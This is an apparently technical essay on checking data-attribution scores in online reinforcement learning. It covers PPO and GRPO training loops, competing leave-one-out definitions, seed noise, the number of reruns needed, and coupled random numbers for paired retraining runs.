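# Checking data attribution in online reinforcement learning against retraining with coupled random seeds

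## What it means to check an episode's influence by retraining

Data attribution is the study of how much a particular piece of training data changed the trained model. An attribution method gives each piece a score, usually without retraining the model, because one extra training run per piece would take too much compute for all but toy models. A researcher can check the scores for a few pieces by leaving out one at a time, retraining, and seeing whether the model changes by as much as the score predicted.

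It is fairly clear what retraining without one example means for a model trained on a fixed collection of photographs, but much less clear in online reinforcement learning. There, the model learns by trial and error, alternating between acting and updating, and its own actions supply the data for the next update. If one early attempt is left out, the model behaves differently afterwards and so learns from different data. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) presented *A Snapshot of Influence* as the first study of data attribution for online reinforcement learning, and the few papers since then have defined the effect of a piece of data in several incompatible ways. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, argues that disagreements in this literature are usually about which counterfactual to estimate, and much less about how well it is estimated.

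### The training loop

Much of this work uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a simulated robot the action is a set of joint movements; for a language model it is the next token. PPO trains the policy in rounds, and one round goes like this:

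1. The current policy acts, and the program stores each step in a buffer. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, ran eight copies of the simulation for 512 steps each, or 4,096 stored steps per round.
2. A second network, the critic, predicts how much reward is still to come from each state. From the rewards and these predictions the program computes an advantage for each step, an estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's average behaviour in that state.
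3. The program shuffles the buffer into minibatches and takes one gradient step on each. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable, those with a negative advantage less so. In the Ant runs the program went through the whole buffer twenty times.
4. The program discards the buffer, and the updated policy starts the next round.

PPO limits how far step 3 can move the policy. Let $r$ be the probability that the policy being updated gives to a stored action, divided by the probability that the action had when the policy took it. For an action with advantage $\hat{A}$, PPO maximizes

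$$\min\big(r\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big),$$

where the clip function holds $r$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Once a good action has become more than $1+\epsilon$ times as probable as it was, pushing it further earns nothing and its gradient drops to zero. This already matters for attribution, because removing a step at a moment when its gradient is zero has no direct effect on the policy. The kink at the boundary also upsets methods that rely on smooth derivatives, and Liu and colleagues built their filtering method on a variant of PPO that replaces the clipping with a penalty on the distance between old and new policy.

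*Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls GRPO the mainstream algorithm for training language models on problems with checkable answers. GRPO has no critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives every token of a response the same advantage, which is the response's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (*Learning from Own Solutions*, 2026).

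### What there is to remove

A record is the smallest unit in the buffer. It contains one state, the action the policy took there, the reward, the action's log-probability, the critic's prediction, and the advantage. An episode is one complete attempt, from the start until the robot falls over or time runs out, and may contain hundreds of records. A batch is all the data collected in one round. In language-model training, Hu and colleagues treat a prompt and its whole generated answer as a single unit, so a record and an episode are the same thing.

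An occurrence is one use of one record in one gradient step. With twenty passes through the buffer, each Ant record has twenty occurrences. In the language-model experiment of Liu and colleagues, a round collected 64 answers and went through them four times in minibatches of eight, so each answer had four occurrences. Their definition of influence covers the effect of removing one of those four and leaving the other three in place. Measuring an episode's effect on the model requires removing every occurrence of every record in it. Summing the scores of the occurrences is a common shortcut, but it assumes that their effects are additive.

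Rege also treats the realized occurrence as the unit, because the same content can have different effects at different times, when the learner is in a different state. For example, a correct answer to an easy sum may teach a model a lot in the first round and nothing in the three-hundredth.

### What to measure

"How much did the model change?" needs a number to be about, and the literature calls this number the target function. The natural candidate in reinforcement learning is expected return, the total reward that the policy collects per episode on average. Hu and colleagues give two reasons for not using it directly. Returns vary a great deal from one episode to the next, and there is no fixed test set, because the situations on which one would evaluate the policy depend on the policy. They replace it with a surrogate:

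$$f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi^{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\hat{A}^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big].$$

This formula measures whether the model with parameters $\theta$ gives more probability to good actions and less to bad ones, using a fixed set of states and actions from a reference policy and a score for how good each action was. Hu and colleagues use the policy at the start of the round as the reference. Liu and colleagues use the policy at the end of the period they study, and they flip the sign, so a negative effect means that removal helped.

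The surrogate stands in for expected return. Liu and colleagues prove that, with exact advantages, a change in the surrogate matches the change in expected return up to an error that grows with the square of the parameter change. That error is presumably tiny when one record is removed. The guarantee is of little use when a removal is large enough to lead training to very different parameters, and a score that predicts the surrogate well could then predict the return badly.

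Neither quantity helps much in explaining where a particular disposition came from, such as why a model flatters its users or why a driving agent brakes when it does. The target should then be the behaviour itself. Hu and colleagues use the log-probability of a chosen action in a chosen state, and in a driving simulation they traced which records led the agent to slow down behind another car. For a language model, a rate over many prompts is often more useful, and it can change a lot while the return stays the same. Liu and colleagues tested their trained models by having each one continue 200 toxic comments, then averaging the toxicity probabilities a separate classifier gave the continuations.

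### Scores, and the effect they are supposed to estimate

An attribution score is an estimate, made without retraining, of how much a piece of data changed the target function. TracIn, the method that Hu and colleagues adapted, shows the idea at its simplest. Suppose that a gradient step with learning rate $\eta_j$ moves the parameters from $\theta_j$ to $\theta_{j+1}$ in order to reduce a training loss $\ell$. To a first approximation the target $f$ then falls by $\eta_j$ times the sum, over the examples in the minibatch, of the inner product between the gradient of $f$ and the gradient of that example's loss. Each example's share of the sum is its contribution to the step, and its score is the total over all the steps that used it:

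$$\text{TracIn}(z) = \sum_{j:\, z\in\mathcal{B}_j} \eta_j\, \nabla f(\theta_j)\cdot\nabla \ell(\theta_j, z).$$

If the two gradients point the same way, training on the example pushed the target down, and if they are at right angles, it had no effect on the target. Hu and colleagues choose the signs so that a positive score marks a record that helped. The calculation covers only the steps in which the example took part, so it leaves out how the rest of training changed that effect, which can matter a good deal. When Liu and colleagues removed single samples in a simulated moon landing and tracked the consequences over increasing numbers of rounds, they found some samples that looked harmful at first but later turned out to be beneficial. Hu and colleagues list the lack of a clear counterfactual interpretation as a limitation of their framework.

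The counterfactual that people usually want is the leave-one-out effect, which is simple to define for a fixed dataset. If training on all the data gives $\theta$, and training in the same way on everything except the example $z$ gives $\theta^{-z}$, the effect is $f(\theta^{-z}) - f(\theta)$. Random starting weights and data order complicate the measurement, because they make two runs on identical data end in different places (seed noise). Scores can also miss the effect for other reasons. Rege points to a finding by Bae and colleagues that influence functions, the classical family of attribution scores, often approximate something other than literal retraining in practice. Despite these difficulties, the data for the second run is clearly defined as the original dataset without $z$.

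### Three pulls of a lever

In online learning, that last point is no longer certain, even with only three rounds. Suppose a machine has two levers, left and right, that both always pay 1. The policy is a single number, the probability of pulling left, which starts at 0.5. In each round, the learner pulls one lever and then raises the probability of pulling that lever again. It does this with the update rule that Rege uses for such two-armed bandits, and the learning rate in this example is 0.5.

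In the original run, the learner happens to pull left three times, and the probability of left rises from 0.5 to 0.731, then 0.843, then 0.907. Without the first pull's update, the learner would enter round 2 with the probability still at 0.5. How much of the rise is due to the first pull then depends on what we assume about the second and third pulls.

| First pull removed, and then... | Final probability of left | Comparison value | Effect of removal |
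|---|---|---|---|
| the learner updates on the two recorded left pulls | 0.843 | 0.907 | −0.064 |
| the learner pulls again, and gets right, right | 0.157 | 0.907 | −0.750 |
| the learner pulls again, averaged over all possible pulls | 0.500 | 0.668 | −0.168 |

The comparison value in the last row is itself an average over everything that could have followed the first left pull in the original run. All three rows are correct calculations, and the largest effect is nearly twelve times the smallest. The outcome in the second row is common, since a learner that starts round 2 at 0.5 pulls right twice in a row about 37% of the time. It pulls left twice equally often, and the rerun then matches the first row exactly.

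Expected return is 1 in every row because both levers give the same reward. A check that used return as its target would therefore measure no influence from the first pull, even though that pull determined which lever the learner came to prefer in one of these reruns.

Liu and colleagues distinguish two effects of the first pull. The optimization effect is its influence through later parameter updates, with the later data held fixed, and is −0.064 in this example. The sampling effect is its influence through the different data that the changed policy then collects, and it accounts for the rest. The two effects interact, because different data lead to different updates, which lead to different data again. Within a single round the sampling effect is zero, because the buffer is already full when the updates begin. Hu and colleagues confined their scores to one round for this reason, and warned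 that ignoring the sampling effect over many rounds could produce errors that compound exponentially.

There is no sampling effect with a fixed dataset. Rege proves more generally that if the distribution of later data does not depend on the learner's state, holding those data fixed gives the same answer on average as collecting them afresh. Otherwise, the two answers can have opposite signs.

### Taking an episode out

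So far "remove" has meant that the learner skips an update. A real training program can do this in several ways, which measure slightly different things.

For a minibatch of eight, the program adds up eight gradients and divides by eight. Liu and colleagues define removal as deleting the unwanted gradient and still dividing by eight, so the other seven count for exactly as much as before. Rege's version is similar, in that the learner sees the interaction but gives it a weight of zero. One can also delete the record from the buffer and let the program average over what remains. It then divides by seven, so each remaining gradient counts for 14% more, and the measured effect mixes the loss of one record with the extra weight on the others. Larger deletions also reduce the number of gradient steps, because the buffer is smaller, so the retrained model has trained less as well as on different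 data. In their language-model experiment, Hu and colleagues filtered out about half of the data, which roughly halved the optimization time per round.

The third option is to refill the slot with a new episode. This keeps the buffer size and the number of steps the same, but it measures the episode against its replacement, so the result depends on which replacement is collected. It is still the closest of the three to what would have happened if the episode had never occurred, since the program would have kept collecting until the buffer was full. Deleting the gradient term and keeping the divisor unchanged seems cleaner for measuring what the model learned from the episode.

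In GRPO, removing a response can change the advantages of the others, because each advantage depends on the rewards of the whole group. Suppose a model answers a question four times, once correctly, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Under the formula in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Deleting a wrong answer before computing the advantages changes these to 1.41 and −0.71. Deleting the correct answer instead leaves three equal rewards, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If one computes the advantages first and then drops only the correct answer's gradient, the wrong answers keep their −0.58 and training still pushes the model away from them. The last two procedures could both be described as removing the correct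 answer, but they lead to very different retraining runs.

PPO has a milder form of the same problem. The usual advantage estimate for a step uses the rewards of later steps in the same episode, so deleting a record after that calculation doesn't remove its reward from the advantages of earlier records. Removing the whole episode removes those earlier records too, which is a reason to use episodes rather than records as the unit for a retraining check.

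### The second run

Even once the unit, the target and the method of removal are settled, the check compares two runs, and only the original exists. Liu and colleagues define their leave-one-out quantity as the difference between the target after training without the occurrence and the target after the original training, including the changes that removal causes in later sampling. But a policy that samples its actions can continue in many ways, as in the lever example, and the definition does not specify which continuation to use. Rege averages over all of them, for both the original and the altered run, while holding fixed everything up to and including the removed occurrence. In practice this means many reruns with fresh rollouts. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop paper by some of the same researchers as *RL-IF*, keeps the recorded rollouts and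 repeats only the updates (replay), which eliminates the noise but also the removal's effect on later sampling. One could also let the altered policy collect new data using the same random numbers as the original (coupled seeds), in the hope that the two runs differ only where the removal causes a difference.

Which second run we compare with the first matters more because single episodes mostly have small effects. Liu and colleagues report that removing one record often makes a negligible difference to the final policy, while chance in the environment makes retrained policies differ substantially from one another. An unlucky choice of second run can therefore hide the effect completely, and a convenient choice can lead us to measure something other than what the attribution score was meant to predict.

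## Averaging over many reruns with fresh rollouts

One way to stop relying on a single second run is to make many and take the average. The researcher returns to a checkpoint saved just before the program used the episode, trains onward many times with it and many times without it, and lets each of these forked runs collect its own rollouts. The effect of the episode is the difference between the two averages. If $h$ stands for everything that had happened up to that point, including the collection of episode $z$, and $\theta_T$ for the parameters at the end of training, then

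$$\Delta(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta_T)\mid h,\ z \text{ removed}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta_T)\mid h,\ z \text{ kept}\big].$$

Both expectations are taken over all the randomness after $h$. This is essentially the effect that Rege proposes, and in the lever example it is the −0.168 in the last row of the table.

The condition on $h$ is hard to avoid in online reinforcement learning. A run that began with different random numbers would almost certainly never have collected the episode in question, so there would be nothing to remove. With a fixed dataset, one could average over complete training runs from new starting weights, because every run can use the same training examples.

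A developer who asks whether an episode did harm usually wants to know what training would tend to produce without it, and this definition measures that. It includes the sampling effect in full. It doesn't need smooth derivatives, so PPO's clipping is not a problem, and it works for any optimizer and any target function. Its error is easy to state because it shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs.

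A further argument comes from a decomposition that Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, use for fixed datasets. If $\hat{f}$ is a prediction of the retrained model's behaviour and $f$ is what a retraining run actually gives, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{f}-f)^2\big] = \big(\hat{f}-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(f).$$

A better attribution method can shrink the first term but not the second, which comes from the random numbers. Without access to those numbers, the best any method can do is predict the average.

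Ilyas and Engstrom nevertheless think the average is often the wrong target, because it describes what a learning algorithm does in general, and people often ask what an example did to one particular model. They therefore fix all the randomness, which makes the second term zero. They add that anyone who wants the average can compute single-model effects under many seeds and average those. Their objection is weaker against the average defined above, which already fixes the particular run's history up to the removal. Little randomness remains to average over if the episode comes from the last few rounds. If it comes from the first round, however, the average covers nearly all of training, and most of the runs in it may produce models that look nothing like the one being asked about.

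### What RL-LOO leaves open

Liu and colleagues call their leave-one-out quantity RL-LOO. For an occurrence $z^*$ it is

$$\text{RL-LOO}(z^*; f) = f\big(\tilde\theta_T^{\,-z^*}\big) - f\big(\theta_T\big),$$

where $\theta_T$ is the end of the original run and $\tilde\theta_T^{\,-z^*}$ is the end of training without the occurrence. The second term is a number that the researcher already has. The first depends on the actions, environment events and minibatches that come up after the removal, and the formula contains neither an expectation over them nor a rule for drawing them.

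Averaging only the first term is not enough. In the lever example, the original run ended with a probability of 0.907, and reruns without the first pull end at 0.5 on average, a difference of −0.407. But reruns that keep the first pull end at 0.668 on average. The original run was lucky to end 0.239 above that average, and the loss of this luck accounts for more than half of the −0.407. Rerunning with nothing removed would therefore show an average "effect" of −0.239. This shift is the same for every record removed at the same point, so it does not change their ranking, but it distorts the sizes of the effects and can reverse their signs. Correcting for it requires a control group of reruns with nothing removed.

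The theory in the same paper suggests another reading of the definition. To prove an error bound for RL-IF, their attribution score, Liu and colleagues leave out minibatch noise and assume that later rounds follow the average gradient over everything the policy might collect, as if each round had unlimited data. The result can differ from an average over real runs. The lever learner shifts its log-odds by 0.5 divided by the probability of the lever it pulled, so the shifts towards left and right cancel on average. With average updates, the probability of left would stay at 0.731 with the first pull and at 0.5 without it, which makes the effect −0.231 instead of −0.168. In their experiments with resampled rollouts, however, Liu and colleagues average over many random retraining runs, which seems the most natural reading of the definition.

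### The mean and the rest of the distribution

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, go further and try to explain the whole distribution of outcomes. They treat a trained model as one draw from a distribution that depends on the dataset, and define an example's influence as some measure of the difference between the distributions with and without that example. The measure can be the difference in means, which gives the quantity above, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the outcomes of one distribution to turn it into the other.

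The choice affects which examples look important. In a small curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing a different one shifted it only modestly but made the retrained models disagree far more. On a dataset of handwritten digits, they picked out examples whose removal they predicted would change the variance a lot and the mean very little, and retraining confirmed the prediction. Both tasks were supervised, with random starting weights and batches, so no policy collected its own data.

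A similar case could arise in reinforcement learning. Suppose every run that includes a certain early episode produces a model that flatters its users 10% of the time. Without the episode, nine runs in ten produce a model that never flatters users, and the tenth produces one that always does. The mean flattery rate is 10% in both cases, so the average effect is zero, but most developers would still consider the episode important. Because rollouts feed back into training, they could well split runs in this way, so it seems wise to look at the individual outcomes as well as their mean.

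Mlodozeniec and colleagues also offer a new explanation for an old complaint about attribution scores, that they fail to predict the results of leave-one-out retraining. Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution, so a handful of retrained models is too few to detect the change, and even a perfect score would correlate poorly with the measurements. They describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy". A low correlation is therefore evidence against a score only if we know how noisy the measurements were.

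### Where the noise comes from

| Source | What varies | Still present in forked runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | the starting weights | no |
| Environment | starting states, chance events, which prompts come up | yes |
| Action sampling | the actions or tokens that the policy draws | yes |
| Minibatch order | how the program shuffles the buffer | yes |
| Hardware | rounding, when processors add numbers in a different order | yes |
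| Finite evaluation | the episodes or answers used to measure the target | yes |

Language-model training often has no initialization noise, because every run starts from the same weights. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trained a model to locate items on a computer screen, the seed controlled the choice and order of the 8,000 training prompts and the sampling of rollouts. The starting checkpoint was byte-identical across runs, and the evaluation was deterministic. Scores from three seeds still differed by up to 0.9 percentage points on one of the three tests.

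Measurements outside reinforcement learning suggest that the effects of different sources of randomness overlap, so fixing one source does not remove a separate share of the spread. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small language models five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. Five runs give a standard deviation only to within about a third, so the ranking means little, but either source alone produced nearly the whole spread. *The FID Lottery* (2026) found the same overlap in an image generator. With all three of the generator's seeded sources held fixed, 24 retraining runs still differed because of hardware rounding, with about a ninth of the full spread.

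The likely reason is that training amplifies small differences, so almost any disturbance makes a run diverge. If that also holds for online reinforcement learning, starting from a shared checkpoint removes the initialization noise but leaves most of the spread across reruns, at least when many rounds remain.

Evaluation noise is different, because it arises after training and the researcher can reduce it without training again. Suppose the target is the rate of a behaviour that a model shows 10% of the time, measured on 1,000 independent samples. The standard error is

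$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{1000}} \approx 0.0095,$$

or 0.95 percentage points. For the difference between two models it is about 1.34 points. If removing an episode lowered the true rate from 10% to 9.5%, a single pair of evaluations would show nothing useful, even if the two training runs contained no other noise. Bringing the standard error for one model down to 0.1 points would take 90,000 samples.

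That many samples is usually unnecessary, because the variances of training and evaluation add up. If the true rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, its variance is 4, and evaluation on 1,000 samples adds 0.9. Ten times as many samples would cut the total from 4.9 to 4.09, so the same precision would take about one-sixth fewer runs. Adding even more samples could reduce the variance by at most another 0.09. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained on random rewards, stresses that training seeds are the units of replication and that 200 evaluation questions do not amount to 200 training runs.

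Evaluation noise can be larger or smaller than the variation between training runs, depending on the test. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) evaluated fixed checkpoints three times each and found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points on a set of 30 competition problems, compared with 0.3 points between three training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between training runs was about twice as large as the error from its benchmark's limited size.

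### How large it is

Researchers have known for years that reinforcement learning results depend on the random seed. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, ten times with the same settings and different seeds, using TRPO, a forerunner of PPO. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016. If someone had deleted an episode from the second group, they could have attributed the whole gap to the deletion. The p-value overstates the case a little, because there are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some show larger gaps than others. More recent work still finds that a few seeds are not enough in control tasks. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement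 learning, ran 20 seeds in each of eight environments and found that in three of them the uncertainty interval was still about 30% wide after ten seeds.

Several papers on language models ran GRPO three times with different seeds. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) and *QLPO* (2026) averaged accuracy over five or six benchmarks. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) used problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and counted how often a model solved a problem within a given number of attempts. The standard deviations in the last four rows are calculated from the scores of the individual runs.

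| Source | Target function | Mean | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | average accuracy, 7B model | 58.9% | 0.44 points |
| *QLPO* | average accuracy, 7B model | 68.7% | 0.5 points |
| *QLPO* | response length, same runs | 9,256 tokens | 1,076 tokens |
| *Bringing Value Models Back* | average accuracy | 50.0% | 0.4 points |
| *Bringing Value Models Back* | accuracy on AIME 2024 alone | 25.1% | 1.2 points |
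| *When Correct Solutions Repeat* | AIME, one attempt | 8.2% | 0.6 points |
| *When Correct Solutions Repeat* | AIME, up to 256 attempts | 45.2% | 2.3 points |

Half a point is a fair guess for accuracy averaged over several benchmarks, but a poor one for other targets. In the *QLPO* runs, response length varied by nearly 12% of its mean while accuracy varied by less than 1%, presumably because the reward constrains accuracy more than length. Someone tracing a disposition such as flattery should probably expect variation closer to that of length, and should measure it before planning reruns.

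Three runs also give a poor estimate of spread. If the outcomes are roughly normal, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. The rough agreement between papers on accuracy is reassuring, but it has exceptions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning on language models, reports a seed-to-seed standard deviation of about 5 points in its own training runs.

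### How many runs an effect needs

Suppose each group contains $n$ independent runs and the target has standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs in both. The difference between the two group averages then has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A two-sided test at the 5% level calls the difference real when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true effect $\delta$ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

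$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

| Effect, in standard deviations | Runs per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 |

*What Broke & Why* applies the same formula to comparisons of training recipes, and finds that detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per recipe and a 2-point gain about 99. Attribution is harder because the effects are much smaller. Even in the lever game, where a single pull accounts for a third of the training data, detecting the effect takes nearly 60 reruns per group, because the effect is −0.168 and the standard deviation is about 0.32.

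For a language model, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations might be a twentieth of a point of accuracy, and detecting it would take about 3,140 training runs in total. A single answer among thousands will often have a smaller effect. The toxicity experiment of Liu and colleagues ran for 300 rounds of 64 answers, or 19,200 in all. If such a run improved the target by 20 points and every answer contributed equally, each would contribute about a thousandth of a point. With a standard deviation of half a point, detecting the effect of one answer would take more than three million runs per group. Influence is surely spread less evenly than this, and a few answers may matter far more than the rest, but one would have to identify them before doing the reruns.

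The number of runs can be reduced in several ways. Episodes from the same round can share one control group, so testing 50 of them takes 51 groups instead of 100. If the goal is only to check whether scores and effects correlate, the estimate of each effect can also be noisier, because the correlation uses all the episodes. The formula also assumes that the runs in the two groups are independent. If each run without the episode shares its random numbers with a run that kept it, part of the noise may cancel. Testing for effects beyond the mean does not reduce the number of runs, since detecting a 10% change in the standard deviation takes more than 800 runs per group even with normally distributed outcomes.

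### The test on FrozenLake

Liu and colleagues ran a direct check of this kind in FrozenLake, a setting small enough to allow it. An agent has to cross a grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and each round collects 2,048 steps. They deleted training samples, let the changed policy collect its own new rollouts, and followed the effect over two rounds. They used 256 retraining runs to estimate the effects. If that means 256 runs for each deletion, with as many controls, the check could reliably detect individual effects down to about a quarter of a standard deviation.

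They then compared the measured effects with three sets of scores. TracIn measures only a sample's immediate effect on the parameters. RL-IF starts with the same effect and tracks it through later updates, using the curvature of the loss to work out whether each update magnifies or shrinks it. The full version adds an estimate of how the changed policy alters the data it collects next.

| Score | Correlation with measured effects | Standard error |
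|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| RL-IF without the sampling effect | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| RL-IF with the sampling effect | 0.69 | 0.04 |

The order suggests that the sampling effect matters, but the errors are too large to establish it. The full version leads the version without the sampling effect by 0.23. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of that gap would be 0.17, so the lead is about 1.4 standard errors. The lead over TracIn is only 0.9 standard errors. These standard errors describe variation between seeds, and there were presumably three seeds, as in the paper's other experiments. With three seeds, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors on each side, and for both weaker scores it would include zero. The scores probably share some of their error because they were compared with the same retraining results, so the differences between scores within each seed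 would be more informative than the separate averages. Noise left in the measured effects also pulls all three correlations towards zero, so the true agreement may be better than these figures.

There is some independent reason to expect a sampling effect in FrozenLake. In group-removal tests on two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, including the sampling effect made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues explain the contrast with a diagnostic ratio. Its numerator is the learning rate times a measure of how strongly the collected data respond to the policy's parameters, and its denominator is the curvature of the loss. The ratio is about 10,000 times larger for FrozenLake than for Ant. This probably exaggerates the contrast, because their bound on the relative size of the sampling effect does not divide by the curvature. Without that division, FrozenLake's figure is only about ten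 times Ant's, because its learning rate is fifty times as high but its collected data respond only about a fifth as strongly. A higher learning rate lets one sample move the policy further before the next rollouts, so the direction of the result is plausible even if its size remains uncertain.

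## Using the same random numbers in both runs

The estimate that detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 3,140 training runs assumes that the runs with the episode and the runs without it are independent, but they don't have to be. A random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed, so a researcher can give both runs the same random numbers, both for chance events in the environment and for sampling actions. Simulation researchers have compared designs this way for decades, and they call the technique common random numbers. For example, to find out whether a second cashier would shorten a shop's queue, they simulate the shop with and without the second cashier, using the same customers arriving at the same times.

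### The variance of a paired difference

Let $Y_i$ be the target function at the end of a run that keeps the episode and uses seed $i$, and $Y'_i$ its value after a run that removes the episode and uses the same seed. Suppose that both have standard deviation $\sigma$ across seeds, and that their correlation is $\rho$. Then

$$\text{Var}(Y'_i - Y_i) = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho),$$

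and the average difference over $n$ pairs has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)/n$. With $\rho = 0$ this is the variance for two independent groups of $n$ runs. If a seed that is lucky for one run tends to be lucky for the other, $\rho$ is positive and the shared luck cancels in the subtraction.

The number of pairs needed is therefore the earlier number of runs per group times $1-\rho$. For an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, 1,570 falls to 157 at $\rho = 0.9$ and to 16 at $\rho = 0.99$. (With so few pairs a t-test needs about 18.)

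Pairing leaves the average effect unchanged, because the mean of a difference is the difference of the means even when the two results are correlated. Glasserman and Yao (1992) explain in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers* that the distribution of each system's results fixes the two variances, so the experimenter controls only the covariance. The average effect stays the same only if each run, looked at alone, behaves as it would with fresh random numbers. A program that gave the same draws to all eight responses to a prompt would break this condition. The responses would be identical, GRPO would have nothing to compare, and the average over pairs would describe a different training procedure. The two runs should share draws with each other, but the draws within each run should be independent.

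Even within one training program, $\rho$ depends on what the researcher removes, the target function and how many rounds follow, so the researcher has to estimate it from a pilot set of pairs.

### When many episodes share the baseline runs

Episodes from the same round can share a control group, so it is practical to make that group large. Its average is then almost exact, so $n$ independent runs without the episode estimate the effect with variance $\sigma^2/n$, half of what two groups of $n$ runs would give. Simple pairing still has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)/n$, which is lower only if $\rho$ is above 0.5. Below that, subtracting the paired run adds more noise than it removes.

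It is better to subtract only the part of the partner's luck that carries over. Let $\bar Y'$ be the average of the $n$ runs without the episode, $\bar Y$ the average of their $n$ partners, and $\mu$ the average of the whole control group. The estimate is

$$\hat\Delta = \bar Y' - \mu - \beta(\bar Y - \mu).$$

If the control group is large enough to treat $\mu$ as known, the variance is $\sigma^2(1 - 2\beta\rho + \beta^2)/n$. It is smallest at $\beta = \rho$, where it equals $\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)/n$. This regression-adjusted difference combines shared random numbers with control variates, a technique that corrects an estimate using a related quantity whose true average is known. Glynn (1994), in *Efficiency Improvement Techniques*, lists both methods among the five that simulation researchers use most.

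The table shows the number of runs without the episode needed to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, given a very large control group.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Independent runs | Simple pairing | Regression-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 785 | 1,570 | 785 |
| 0.3 | 785 | 1,099 | 714 |
| 0.5 | 785 | 785 | 589 |
| 0.9 | 785 | 157 | 149 |
| 0.99 | 785 | 16 | 16 |

With the right $\beta$, the adjusted estimate is never worse than the other two, but it is much better than both only at moderate correlations. The gain over simple pairing comes from the extra baseline runs. A control group of $N$ runs adds $\sigma^2(1-\rho)^2/N$ to the variance, and when $N = n$ the total is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)/n$, the same as with simple pairing. In practice $\beta$ is also estimated from the data, by regressing the runs on their partners, and with a dozen pairs the estimate will be rough.

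### Why one seed is not enough

Starting both runs with the same seed usually keeps them coupled only until soon after they first differ. A standard generator gives out the numbers in its sequence in order, so the same seed guarantees the same sequence but not that each number is used for the same event. Suppose that, after the removal, one answer ends after 212 tokens instead of 215. The next answer then starts three draws early, and every later token, shuffle and choice of prompt uses a number that the original run used for something else, even though the two policies may still be almost identical.

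Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, describe the same fault in epidemic models. In their example, a vaccine saves the first person from infection, so the program never draws an incubation time for that person. The second person's infection then depends on the second number in the sequence instead of the third, so vaccinating the first person can change whether the second is infected, even though the model doesn't connect them. Once draws are misaligned, the correlation between the two runs is weak at best, and Buffalo and colleagues warn that it can turn negative. An older remedy uses a separate sequence for each kind of event. In the training example, this would stop the shorter answer from changing the shuffle, but the next answer would still start three draws early.

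Buffalo and colleagues instead compute each number directly from a label for the event:

$$U_e = g(s, e),$$

where $s$ is the seed, $e$ identifies the event, and $g$ scrambles the two into a number that looks random. There is no position to lose, so a skipped event affects nothing else. Counter-based generators such as Philox and Threefry work this way. Philox takes about twice as long per number as the Mersenne Twister, a common conventional generator, and Threefry is slightly faster than it. Either cost is trivial beside running a language model.

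For a retraining check, the procedure could look like this:

1. Save the policy, any critic, the optimizer's internal state and the full buffer just before the first update that uses the episode.
2. Pick a seed $s$. Compute the draw for each token from $s$ and the token's round, prompt number, response number and position in the response. For a simulated robot, use the round, the copy of the simulation, the episode number and the step. Draws of different kinds, such as action noise and starting states, also need different labels.
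3. To shuffle the buffer, give each slot a number computed from the round, the pass and the slot, then sort the slots by it.
4. In the run without the episode, leave its slots in place with a weight of zero, and keep the original divisor. Deleting one of 64 answers would shift the others between minibatches of eight, and many gradient steps would then differ for no relevant reason.
5. Let both runs continue, each collecting its own rollouts with the same rule for computing draws.
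6. Evaluate both final policies on the same prompts, again with matching draws.
7. Record the difference, and repeat from step 2 with a new seed.

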